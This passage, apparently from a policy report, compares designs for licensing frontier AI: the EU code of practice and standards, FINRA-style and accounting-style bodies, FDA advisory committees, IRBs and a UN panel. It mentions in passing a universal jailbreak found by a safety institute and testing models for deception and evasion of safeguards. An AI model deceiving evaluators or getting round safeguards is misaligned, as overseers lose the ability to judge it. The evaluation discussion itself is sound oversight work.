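The Commission's original request to CEN and CENELEC covered high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, and left out general-purpose models. For now, a code of practice covers those models. Independent experts drafted it in less than a year, with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Until a European standard replaces the code, developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and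 security, and Meta refused.

The experts finished much faster than the standards committees, but their code lets each developer define the level of systemic risk it considers acceptable, within a general framework. Two companies could follow the code faithfully and reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. A licensing agency would have to set the acceptable level of risk itself.

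### The delayed standards

In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards were due by the end of April 2025, but JTC 21 missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC let the committee publish a standard without a separate final vote if the draft had won approval at public enquiry. They also asked a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. The new target was to make the main standards available by the end of 2026.

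The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, largely because companies had no standards to follow. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed that the rules would apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

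In Europe, a late standard delayed a law by at least 16 months. The possibility of such a delay gives a company that dislikes a law a reason to prolong the drafting of the standard, for instance by raising repeated technical objections. The European delay has simpler explanations, since the subject was new and the committee was large, but a licensing statute should not depend on everyone's good faith. It could provide that if the standards body misses its deadline, the licensing agency's own draft tests take effect until a standard is ready.

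### Who sits on the drafting committees

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, published a study of 143 members of JTC 21. It found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society groups.

The group was arguing for a position, and having a seat doesn't mean having a vote. Since 2022, EU law has allowed only national standards bodies to make the decisions on standards requested by the Commission. But the experts write the texts those bodies vote on, and few national officials could rewrite a chapter on testing neural networks. A large company can also pay someone to follow a standard for three years, while a charity may have to choose which meetings to attend. The EU subsidises organisations representing consumers, workers and small businesses, but they can only take part, not vote.

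Developers know things about their models that nobody else does, so excluding industry would be a mistake. For an AI licence, a better safeguard against industry influence would be to pay independent experts to attend drafting meetings, publish each participant's employer, and require the drafting group to answer objections in writing. The licensor could then see which companies had asked for an easier test and why the group agreed.

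### Private certifiers and the PIP scandal

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets a standard. For riskier products, EU law gives this job to notified bodies, which are mostly private firms. A national authority approves them and notifies the Commission, and manufacturers choose and pay their own. Under the AI Act, developers of most high-risk systems do their own assessments. Notified bodies assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment. They have no role in approving general-purpose models.

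A certifier may see little of what a company does. The German firm TÜV Rheinland assessed the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

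Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that the firm would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or examine business records. However, they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it. One French appeal court cleared the firm in 2015, and another found it negligent in 2021.

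Any inspector might have missed deliberate fraud like PIP's. But TÜV Rheinland was assessing PIP's procedures, and the company could prepare for each visit. Europe's newer medical device rules require an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on samples.

An AI evaluator who read a developer's safety policies and arrived by appointment would be in a similar position. Computing logs could do what invoices would have done at PIP, because they record training runs that a developer might leave out of its application. The evaluator should also test the version that customers or employees use, because a developer could prepare a more cautious copy for the test. A certifier also needs a duty to look for problems before anyone reports them.

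### What safety institutes can add

AI safety institutes are government organisations that study and test advanced models. Britain has one, now called the AI Security Institute, and the American equivalent is CAISI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that they are well placed to help write standards because they have technical staff, official standing and contacts abroad. They also do not depend on selling standards. The paper considers three groups in which they could work:

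| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 11 original signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, including the US, the UK, Japan and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The US and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All the countries in SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability, the study of how models work internally |

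The paper's ratings are judgements, not measurements, and one fits badly with other evidence in the paper. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) considered testing practices and incident response plans ready to standardise, and listed interpretability among the subjects that needed more scientific work first. A licensor could therefore require a standard incident response plan now, but a compulsory interpretability test might give a false sense of certainty.

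Institutes can supply the recent experience with real models that a slow committee lacks. Gadinis (2026) recounts in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found a universal jailbreak and published the result. ISO could put stable requirements, such as how to report results and protect testers' independence, in a standard, while an institute could update the tests every few months.

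But an institute's independence depends on its government. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months. No one gave a reason, though observers believed that CAISI had lost influence in disputes within the administration. Officials had replaced the first choice for the job, Colin Burns, because he had worked at Anthropic. An agency that hires no one who has worked for a developer reduces one conflict of interest but rules out many of the people who could write a good test.

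### The Hassabis plan for a Frontier AI Standards Body

The idea of an industry-funded body to regulate AI was already in circulation before Hassabis adopted it. An article in Lawfare traces it to a proposal its author made in April 2026, which Google took up in June under the name "FARO". On 14 July, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, set out a plan modelled on the stockbrokers' regulator, FINRA (the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority). It would work as follows:

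1. The United States sets up a standards body under federal oversight. Its board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.
2. The AI industry provides most of the money, which has to be enough to hire leading specialists and pay for large-scale testing.
3. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and the scores that make a model "Frontier-class". Smaller developers whose models fall below those scores are exempt.
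4. Frontier developers voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. The body works with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for cyber and biological dangers, deception and attempts to get around safeguards.
5. Once the assessment has proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass it before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
6. Developers work with the body to fix critical flaws found after release. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among them.

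Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, that most of the board would be independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Industry and government would also have seats. He wanted the body running before the end of 2026.

The fifth step would turn the standards body into a licensor. The body would already be deciding which models to cover and what they had to pass, and running or commissioning the tests. One organisation would then make at least four of the six licensing decisions. The plan also leaves open who decides when the assessment works well enough to become compulsory. If the board decides, its industry members will help determine when their own companies can no longer release models without passing. Congress could instead give that decision to a public agency, or set a date.

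The review period also has a gap, because "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum. During the voluntary stage, a developer could hand over a model the day before release and still say that it had taken part. A mandatory version would need a minimum period, with the power to extend it if early test results were alarming.

On other points the plan is stronger than the ISO system. The body would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. It would consult developers about the tests at first but eventually write its own secret ones, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. The rules would cover foreign and open models as well as American commercial ones.

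### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private, non-profit corporation that took its present form in 2007. Firms that sell securities to the American public must generally join it, and brokers must pass its exams, so FINRA is effectively a licensing body. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. Members' fees pay for most of this.

Its by-laws require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, three from large firms and one from a medium-sized firm. This stops the biggest brokers from choosing all of the industry's representatives.

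The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules after public comment, and it hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. It can also inspect FINRA, remove its officers or governors for misconduct, and withdraw its registration.

An AI version would lack some of these protections. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk offending one of them. A body funded equally by six frontier developers would lose a sixth of its income if one stopped paying. The developers could also agree among themselves more easily than thousands of brokers could. The SEC has decades of experience checking FINRA's work, and no federal agency has comparable experience with AI. Kahn adds that no federal agency except the SEC has a law expressly allowing it to hand some of its powers to self-regulatory organisations and supervise them. Using a different supervisor would probably require a new law.

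### FINRA's record

Kahn reports several criticisms of FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers say that it has done little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low, and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

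In the first year that FINRA had the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labeled none, according to a study by SLCG Economic Consulting. Using public records of customer complaints, regulatory problems and links to expelled firms, SLCG identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved the label.

SLCG advises firms involved in securities litigation, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Some of the 13 firms might also have avoided the label in ways that FINRA's rule allows. A brokerage that exceeds the numerical limits gets one chance to dismiss staff and fall back below them, and it can contest the label before a hearing officer. Even so, a year without a single label suggests that the procedure was slow to reach the firms it was meant for. A developer with a dangerous model could do a great deal of harm during such a procedure.

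The evidence shows that a majority of outside governors and a federal supervisor are not enough to settle doubts about a regulator's independence, but it doesn't establish that a government agency would have done better with the same brokers. An AI body could reduce doubts about its own independence by publishing how many models it tested, how many failed and what happened next.

### Reactions and Bengio's objection

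According to Kahn, Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who generally opposes licence-like rules, preferred it to direct government regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found broad agreement among Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei on outside testing and on a body that could limit access to dangerous models. They agreed less than this suggests, because OpenAI's blueprint of the previous month had left the final decision on release to the developer.

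Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who had helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice, objected to the voluntary start. In a statement that Kahn quoted, he said he understood the practical case for it, but "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also wanted independent auditors to check whether companies had met the standards.

A voluntary trial period is useful because new tests may be wrong, and a flawed compulsory test could block harmless models. But if developers expect the tests to become compulsory once the trial succeeds, some have a reason to keep finding fault with them. Congress could remove much of that incentive with a roadmap, for example by making the review compulsory on a fixed date and requiring the standards body to explain publicly why any test was not ready by then.

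Others doubted the whole approach. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that self-regulation was not viable. Steele (2026) drew a comparison with financial regulation in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* and concluded that self-regulatory organisations can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards and that independent audits be mandatory.

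Hassabis could answer that independent experts would control the board, which is a fair reply to the charge that companies would set the rules alone. But the standards body would still depend on industry money, and he would still need to explain why a private board should decide how much public danger is acceptable.

### The accounting alternative

Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests copying accounting instead of FINRA. Accountants' organisations founded an international standards committee in 1973. It remained a club for about 25 years, until the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new board took over. Its full-time members gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities gained a veto over appointments to the board, but no other power over it. More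 than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

For AI, a similar board would write the requirements, and separate auditors would check whether each laboratory had met them. Gadinis thinks the auditors are the easier part. California had just begun registering them, but they had no common written standard to inspect against. The board could start from what companies already do. Microsoft, for instance, has internally reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and one review led it to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras.

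Gadinis argues for this design mainly because of the president's power over federal agencies. By his account, the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026 left every agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. A FINRA for AI would therefore depend on the industry for funding and answer to a supervisor whom the president could dismiss. An accounting-style board would give officials less opportunity to favour a particular company.

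One weakness of the comparison with accounting is that a company that breaks accounting rules can mislead its investors, while an AI system could break into other companies' computers. Checking that a laboratory followed a procedure is not enough if the procedure itself misses a dangerous ability. The board could write the standard, but a public licensor would still need test results for each major model and the power to refuse it a license.

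### What became of the White House version

Days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration was considering a similar plan. According to the report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Under the plan, an independent regulator would report to the SEC. Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks would join AI companies in setting safety standards, so developers would at least have to negotiate with some of their most exposed customers.

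The plan left open who would pay for the regulator, what tests it would use, and what the SEC would do about AI companies. Officials then circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Progress on the order had reportedly stopped by 28 August (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*).

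By mid-September, Gadinis was describing a version that would report to a Treasury official instead. That week Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The voluntary Joint Commitment, signed later that month, borrowed outside auditing and shared standards from the FINRA idea but created no new body. Jay Clayton, who according to Stan chairs the task force overseeing those pledges, has experience supervising FINRA as a former SEC chair.

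Congress had by then moved towards a public regulator. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would put one in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which makes it a true licensing bill, and would have independent verification organisations do the testing. The FRONTIER Act would also use such organisations, but without binding federal safety standards, so different verifiers could test for different things. The draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators work inside the companies and test models against the government's own standards. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, about half the time ISO often needs to write a standard.

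## Giving academic and ethics boards their part

All three Senate proposals would let government officials make the final decision about a dangerous model. These officials answer to the president and need experts to interpret the test results, and many of those experts work for AI companies. The main reason to give university scientists and ethicists a part in licensing is that they usually work for neither the government nor a developer. Their influence depends on what happens when the licensing agency disagrees with them.

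### Advice, explanation and veto

A board with advisory power gives an opinion that the agency may ignore. If the board has explanatory power, an agency that rejects its opinion must publish its reasons. A board with a veto can stop a licence that the agency wants to grant.

Suppose a board finds that nobody has tested whether a new model could help someone make a nerve agent. An advisory board could put this in a report. A board with explanatory power could make the agency explain publicly why it was licensing the model anyway, and a court could examine the explanation. A board with a veto could keep the model off the market until somebody ran the test.

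Scholars are best suited to licensing decisions that depend mostly on evidence, such as where the tests have gaps or whether an appeal has scientific merit. They are not well suited to setting the level of acceptable risk, suspending a model in an emergency or running the main tests. Professors have classes to teach and cannot be on call all night, and the main tests need secure computers and permanent staff. It is harder to decide whether scholars should have a say in granting the licence, but boards in medicine and environmental regulation have decades of experience with each of the three powers.

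### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has about 30 advisory committees, made up mostly of outside experts. They discuss drugs and other products in public and often vote on whether the FDA should approve them, but the agency makes the final decision.

Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, studied 409 advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes they could compare, or 88%. By late 2022 it had approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported and a third of those they opposed. Many of the approvals after a negative vote came years later, when there may have been better evidence. But the FDA seldom showed any new evidence to the committee, and only eight meetings returned to a question a committee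 had already voted on.

The high rate of agreement does not prove that the committees had much influence. Officials may have followed their advice, but Daval and colleagues point out that the advisers may instead have predicted what the FDA would do, or that the FDA may have organised the meetings to favour the decision it wanted.

Studies also disagree on whether the advisers or the officials are more cautious. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* found that the FDA departed from 22% of recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA was usually more lenient, partly because their study followed the drugs for longer. In July 2026 a committee voted eight to six, with one abstention, to recommend letting specialist pharmacies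 dispense two peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people inject for their supposed health benefits, according to RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*. FDA staff had advised against it, Semuels (2026) reported in *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides*. An AI licensing law should therefore not assume that a board of experts will always be stricter than officials.

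An agency can stop consulting its advisers if it finds their advice inconvenient. The FDA held 50 advisory meetings on human drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Across all its committees, it held 38 meetings in 2024 and 14 in 2025, according to Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* reported a calculation by the investment bank Jefferies that the FDA went against three of seven recommendations in 2025, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend, but the decline in meetings is clearer.

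One official defended holding fewer meetings, telling reporters that the committees were slow and costly and that their members did not do their homework. The FDA has instead held "expert panels" on subjects it chose itself. Craven (2026), in *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*, reports that Daval and a colleague argue these panels may break the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs how federal agencies use outside advisers. An AI statute could prevent this substitution by listing when the agency must consult its board, such as when it wants to license a model that failed a test.

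### The approval of aducanumab

In November 2020 an FDA committee considered aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. The company had stopped two large trials early because an interim analysis predicted that the drug would not work. It then reanalyzed the data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit. About 35% of patients on the high dose developed brain swelling, mostly without symptoms. Ten of the committee's 11 members voted against the drug and one abstained, according to *Conventional Versus New Treatment*.

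The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 on different grounds. Its accelerated procedure allows it to approve a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes a biological marker in a way that is likely to mean a benefit for patients. Aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA accepted this as enough. Heidebrink and Paulson (2024), in *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*, note that officials had not asked the committee whether the amyloid results met the criteria for such a marker. Three committee members resigned. A congressional investigation later criticised the unusually close collaboration between the FDA and Biogen, and found that the agency had dismissed an unfavourable review by its own statisticians.

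Few patients took the drug. The Cleveland Clinic and several other health systems declined to offer it, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, would pay for it only in approved studies. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it was discontinuing aducanumab, citing a change in priorities, according to *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*. At its public meeting, the committee had given the hospitals and Medicare a detailed account of what was wrong with the evidence, though they may have reached their decisions without its help.

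An AI licensor could not rely on customers to correct its mistakes in this way, because criminals can use a model against companies that refused to buy it. So the board would have to influence the decision before release. It should be able to add its own questions to the agency's, and if the agency changed its grounds for approval after the vote, it should have to consult the board again.

### Making an agency explain itself

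The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to explain any important difference between the standards it proposes and the recommendations of its Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee.

In 2006 the committee recommended lowering the annual limit on fine particles, which damage the lungs and heart, from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 13 or 14. The EPA kept it at 15. States and environmental groups sued, and in 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained why its limit would protect public health. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012.

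The scientists could not set the limit themselves, but their advice gave the court something to compare with the EPA's reasoning. The process was slow, and the old limit remained in force for six years after the EPA rejected their advice. Six years would be far too long to leave a disputed AI licence in force, especially for a model that people can download. A licensing law could address this by requiring the licensing agency to publish its reasons two weeks before a disputed licence takes effect, so that opponents have time to ask a court for a delay.

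### What review boards do with a veto

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve most medical research on people before it begins. Congress required such boards for federally funded research in 1974, two years after the press revealed that government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study the disease. An IRB has at least five members, including a scientist and a nonscientist. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it.

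Boards often disagree about the same study. In 2006 Lee Green and colleagues described seeking approval for one observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs sites. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full one, and one refused it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days. In 2004 Seema Shah and colleagues asked 188 IRB chairs to classify the risk to children of an allergy skin test. Some 23% called it minimal, while 27% put it in the highest of the three categories. Neither study shows which boards were right, but the researchers who got the harshest answers could reasonably have thought them arbitrary.

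Some boards are also easy to fool. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, described an undercover investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Investigators invented a company, a researcher with false credentials and a device to help women heal after surgery. They sent the proposed study to three independent IRBs, which have no ties to the institutions that do the research. One board approved it unanimously after minor changes and described it in the minutes as "probably very safe", without having checked the false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device. An employee of another board called the study "junk", and a member of the third called it "the riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

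The investigators also set up a fake IRB and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery. The Department of Health and Human Services put the fake board in its public directory without checking that it existed.

GAO chose boards with light paperwork, so its test does not show how often IRBs make such mistakes. But a company looking for an easy approval would choose boards the same way. If each board had a one-in-three chance of approving a bad study, a company that could try three in turn would have about a 70% chance of getting the study approved.

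The board that approved the fictitious study eventually closed, but independent boards' share of reviews of experimental drug research grew from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). Private equity firms have invested in these boards, and some policymakers worry that a board that earns more by reviewing more studies will be less careful. About 2,300 boards operate in the United States, and the FDA carried out an average of 133 inspections a year. Neither the FDA nor the health department's research office had ever assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people.

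A veto over AI licences would need stricter rules than these. One board should hear every application, so that developers could not look for a more lenient one. It should have a deadline and a published list of grounds for refusal, and it should receive no fees from applicants. The government could also do what GAO did and occasionally send the board an application with a serious hidden flaw.

### Boards that companies create for themselves

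A company can set up its own ethics board without waiting for a law. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. The council's eight outside members included academics, a former diplomat and the head of a drone company. They planned to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it met.

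Google was responding to a staff revolt, not to advice it disliked, since the council had not given any. The episode still shows how little protection such a board has, because the company had chosen the members and could abolish the council whenever it became a nuisance.

In 2022 a majority of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, advised against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. Board members can embarrass a company into changing course by resigning, but they can do so only once.

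The six developers that signed the Joint Commitment have promised to try to set up independent board committees to check their compliance. Those committees could notice problems that outsiders would miss, but they should not replace a public board, because each company would still choose its own overseers.

### Choosing, paying and removing members

The FDA usually asks the public to nominate committee members, though the health secretary or the FDA commissioner can also appoint them directly. Standing members serve for up to four years, and the government pays them as part-time employees. The secretary or the commissioner can remove them.

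Before each meeting, members of an FDA advisory committee fill in a confidential form about their investments, grants, contracts and consulting, and those of their spouses and dependent children. If the FDA finds a conflict, it can exclude the member or, if it needs the member's expertise, grant a waiver. It must publish a waiver for a financial conflict at least 15 days before the meeting. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) examined 17 meetings about opioids and other pain treatments between 2018 and 2025. Out of 496 invitations, members stepped aside or were excluded 15 times, and the FDA granted one financial waiver, to a member who owned shares in two competing firms.

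These rules are fairly thorough, but outsiders cannot tell how the FDA applies them. In 2019 it withdrew its ten-step guide to judging conflicts of interest, and it had not published a replacement by March 2026. Members of the public who speak at meetings do not have to disclose anything. PharmaVoice reported that 43% of 1,481 public testimonies came from people who voluntarily disclosed a conflict, often that a drug company had paid for their travel.

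Politicians can also control a board by replacing its members. In 2021 Michael Regan, President Joe Biden's new EPA head, dismissed the whole clean air committee, saying he wanted to restore its scientific integrity. In 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and chose new ones. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued, and in March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against the changes, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The injunction may not last. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps in Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reported that one appeals judge said he could not tell what authority supported part of the order. At the FDA, three officials told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new committee members,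 which career staff had previously done.

An AI board could have nine members who serve six years and cannot be reappointed, with three leaving every two years. Scientific academies would draw up a shortlist, the government would choose from it, and nobody could dismiss a member except for misconduct. A new administration would then need about four years to replace a majority.

In the United States, these protections would be easier to give to an advisory board than to one with a veto, so an advisory board might be more independent. Someone who can block a federal licence would probably count as an officer of the government, whom only the president, a court or the head of a department can appoint. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president might also be able to dismiss that person at will.

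### How much AI researchers depend on industry

Finding nine AI experts with no ties to the industry would be difficult. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of health research. They examined computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 83 AI researchers whose funding they could establish, 48, or 58%, had received money from a large technology company. The share was the same among those who had written about AI ethics, and rose to 32 out of 33 in that group when the Abdallas also counted ties such as past jobs and internships.

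These figures come from four elite universities, rely on what professors chose to put on their CVs, and do not show that the money changed anyone's opinions. But later research suggests that the dependence has grown. Mohamed Abdalla and other colleagues found in 2023 that industry's presence among authors of language technology research grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022. In the same year, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. A professor who has never taken a company's money may still have students who hope to work there.

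Drug regulation provides some evidence about which ties matter most. In a 2014 study of FDA committee votes from 1997 to 2011, Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review were more likely than others to vote for the drug. Members with ties to that company and its competitors showed no such bias. If AI researchers behave similarly, a professor with small grants from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI may be a safer judge of an OpenAI model than one with a single grant from OpenAI. The board could exclude anyone tied mainly to the applicant or to one of its rivals, and accept some members with smaller ties to several companies.

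The disclosure forms would also have to cover support other than money from AI companies, such as free computing time or early access to a model. A scientist whose next paper depended on either might hesitate to offend the company that provided it.

### The United Nations scientific panel

The United Nations already has a board of AI experts, though the board has no power over licences. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them, no more than two from any country, and the Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. At their first meeting, they elected Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Members must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests.

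The panel's main job is to write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. It can also publish shorter briefs. UN officials cannot edit its findings. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the panel "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy".

Even this modest mandate met opposition. The United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments and called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's authority, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Ukraine abstained, objecting that the member Russia had nominated helped manage a state-owned bank. Governments would disagree more about which members are independent enough if the panel could stop a company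 from releasing a product, rather than only write reports.

The panel reviews existing research and does not test models, so it could not judge an individual application. It could help with the first of the six decisions by warning governments about a new danger that their licensing laws do not cover. A national law could require the licensing agency to respond to each annual report, which would give the panel some explanatory power without changing its UN mandate.

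### ControlAI's safety board

ControlAI, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, has proposed a licensing system in which scientists would have a formal but limited role. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three kinds of licence:

- a training licence for models that need more than 10²⁵ operations;
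- a compute licence for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second;
- an application licence for developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval if they do not make it much more capable.

A data centre at the compute limit would need more than three years at full speed to train a model using 10²⁵ operations, so the second licence would cover many facilities that could not train a frontier model on their own in a reasonable time.

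An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a developer to shut down a model. A Scientific Advisory Group would give the board "expert input" on capabilities, risks and safety measures. In the American version, ControlAI adds a panel of commissioners to head the agency. The president would nominate them and the Senate would confirm them, with staggered terms and a rough balance between the parties. Fees from developers could pay for the agency. The advisory group would draw on universities such as MIT, Harvard, Yale and Stanford.

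This design sensibly does not give part-time advisers the power to shut down a model. But the proposal does not require the safety board to consult the scientists before a particular decision or to explain why it rejected their advice. The advisory group could therefore lose influence, as the FDA's committees have. The proposal also sets no conflict-of-interest rules for the group, although MIT and Stanford are two of the four universities where the Abdallas found so much industry funding.

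The safety board's own job would involve value judgments as well as science. ControlAI wants to prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and AI that improves other AI. Engineers can measure how much of a laboratory's code a model writes, but someone has to decide how much is too much, and that choice could cost companies billions or delay new medicines. If the legislature did not decide such questions in the statute, the experts on the board would have to.

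### The objection that nobody elected them

Opponents can reasonably ask why a few professors should be able to stop a product that millions of people want. Voters could not remove these professors, just as they cannot remove the members of a standards committee. Scholars may also share political views or professional interests that differ from the public's.

Supporters can reply that democracies often give limited powers to unelected officials, such as judges who can overrule ministers and central bankers who set interest rates. Elected legislators create these positions, define their powers and can change the law if they dislike the results. Decisions about when to release AI models are also undemocratic at present, since the executives who make them answer to shareholders. Independence from elections also helps make a board useful, because a politician may want to please a large employer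 or punish a critic.

This reply is convincing for advice and explanation, because officials who answer to elected politicians still make the decision. It is less convincing for a veto, and least convincing when the law tells a board only to keep AI "safe". A legislature that wanted to give scholars a veto could limit it to factual questions, such as whether the developer had completed every required test for biological weapons. The board could also include a few lay members, as IRBs do.

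The legislature could then let a minister overrule the board's veto by signing a public statement of reasons. This would keep the board from blocking harmless models indefinitely, but a minister who licensed a dangerous model against the board's findings would have to defend that choice to voters.

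## Sharing authority across a coalition of states

A minister who licenses a dangerous model has to defend the decision only to voters at home, but the model could also harm people in other countries. Governments could share the power to license in three main ways. Under mutual recognition, each government issues its own licences and agrees to accept the others'. An international body could instead certify that each government's licensing system is good enough, or it could license developers itself.

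| Arrangement | Who judges the model | What a government gives up | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | The developer's home government | Its own check on foreign models | The most lenient member decides for everyone |
| Certification of states | The developer's home government, under international audit | The freedom to run its regulator as it likes | Auditors approve a regulator that looks good only on paper |
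| Direct licensing | The international body | The licensing decision | Important countries refuse to join |

### Accepting another country's licence

Mutual recognition is the cheapest of these options for developers, who would apply once instead of in every market. It also needs no new organisation. Hassabis hopes other countries will adopt the standards of his proposed American body, which would have a similar effect.

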